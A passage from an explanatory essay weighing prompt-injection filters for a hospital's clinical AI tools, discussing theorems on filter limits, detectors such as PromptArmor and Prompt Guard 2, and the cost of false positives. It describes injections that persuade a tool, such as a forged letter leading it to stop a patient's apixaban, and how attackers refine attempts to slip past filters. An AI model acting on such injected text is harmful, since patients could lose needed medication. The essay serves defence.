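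The theorems show only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in the main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses once considered theoretical have later caused real losses, such as a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that took more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't help estimate how often a particular hospital's filter will fail.

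Several of the theorem's assumptions also suit a narrow clinical tool poorly. One is that harmless inputs vary a great deal. Referral letters do, but a form with ten fields and four options in each has only about a million possible entries. That is 20 bits, too few to hold a time-lock puzzle built on a 2,048-bit number, a common size in cryptography. A false entry in the form could still mislead the tool, but that risk does not follow from the theorem.

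The main theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. PromptArmor's detector can be as capable as the agent it protects, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Ball and colleagues object that a filter this powerful would also need to be made safe. In a hospital, this problem is smaller if the detector has no tools and can only remove text, though it could still remove a mention of an allergy. The theorems don't rule out monitors that read a model's activations, because they concern filters without access to the model's internals.

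The result on outputs matters only when harm is hard to recognise because, as Ball and colleagues point out, an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to determine. Software can easily check whether a medication change has a recorded approval, so the theorem is no obstacle to the medication rule, but determining whether a patient should stop apixaban is much harder.

A cardiologist could honestly have written the same words as the forged paragraph. A filter that applies a fixed test to the text alone must treat both versions the same way, so it can't catch every injection that works by persuasion without also blocking some genuine advice.

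### Whether a filter is worth having

Whether a hospital should use a filter depends on how much harm the filter prevents and how much trouble it causes. The theorems and miss rates are not enough to answer this.

One reason to use filters is that many attackers don't adapt. The companies Microsoft caught planting prompts behind summary buttons wanted publicity and weren't trying to defeat a particular hospital's defences. When an attacker sends the same text to many organisations, each of them also has a chance to recognise it. Simple filters suit attacks like these, and Prompt Guard 2 stopped all the instructing injections in Sakib and colleagues' main test.

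A filter also forces a persistent attacker to make more attempts. If it lowers the success rate of each attempt from 10% to 1%, an attacker needs 69 independent attempts instead of seven for at least an even chance of succeeding once. Someone forging letters would have to send 62 more, and the clinic might notice any of them.

The third benefit is evidence. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal one at an early stage. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 50% chance of raising an alert, and the hospital closes the route after the first alert. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

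0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%

Without the alerts, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With them, the chance would be about 6%, even if staff needed three alerts to recognise the attack. The alerts don't help if nobody reads them, and they help little against persuading injections that rarely trigger one.

OpenAI evidently considers filters worthwhile for a related problem, preventing misuse of its models for cyberattacks. It combines refusals learned in training with classifiers and later detection.

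The work a detector creates can still outweigh its benefits. In the example hospital, with 10,000 inputs a day, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate produced more than eight hours of review work daily. If only one injection arrives each year, staff spend about 3,200 hours to catch it, and most hospitals could use that time better.

With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, catching the same injection would take about 32 hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend if a patient would otherwise have gone home without apixaban. A hospital that knows only its filter's miss rate can't tell which of these situations it is in.
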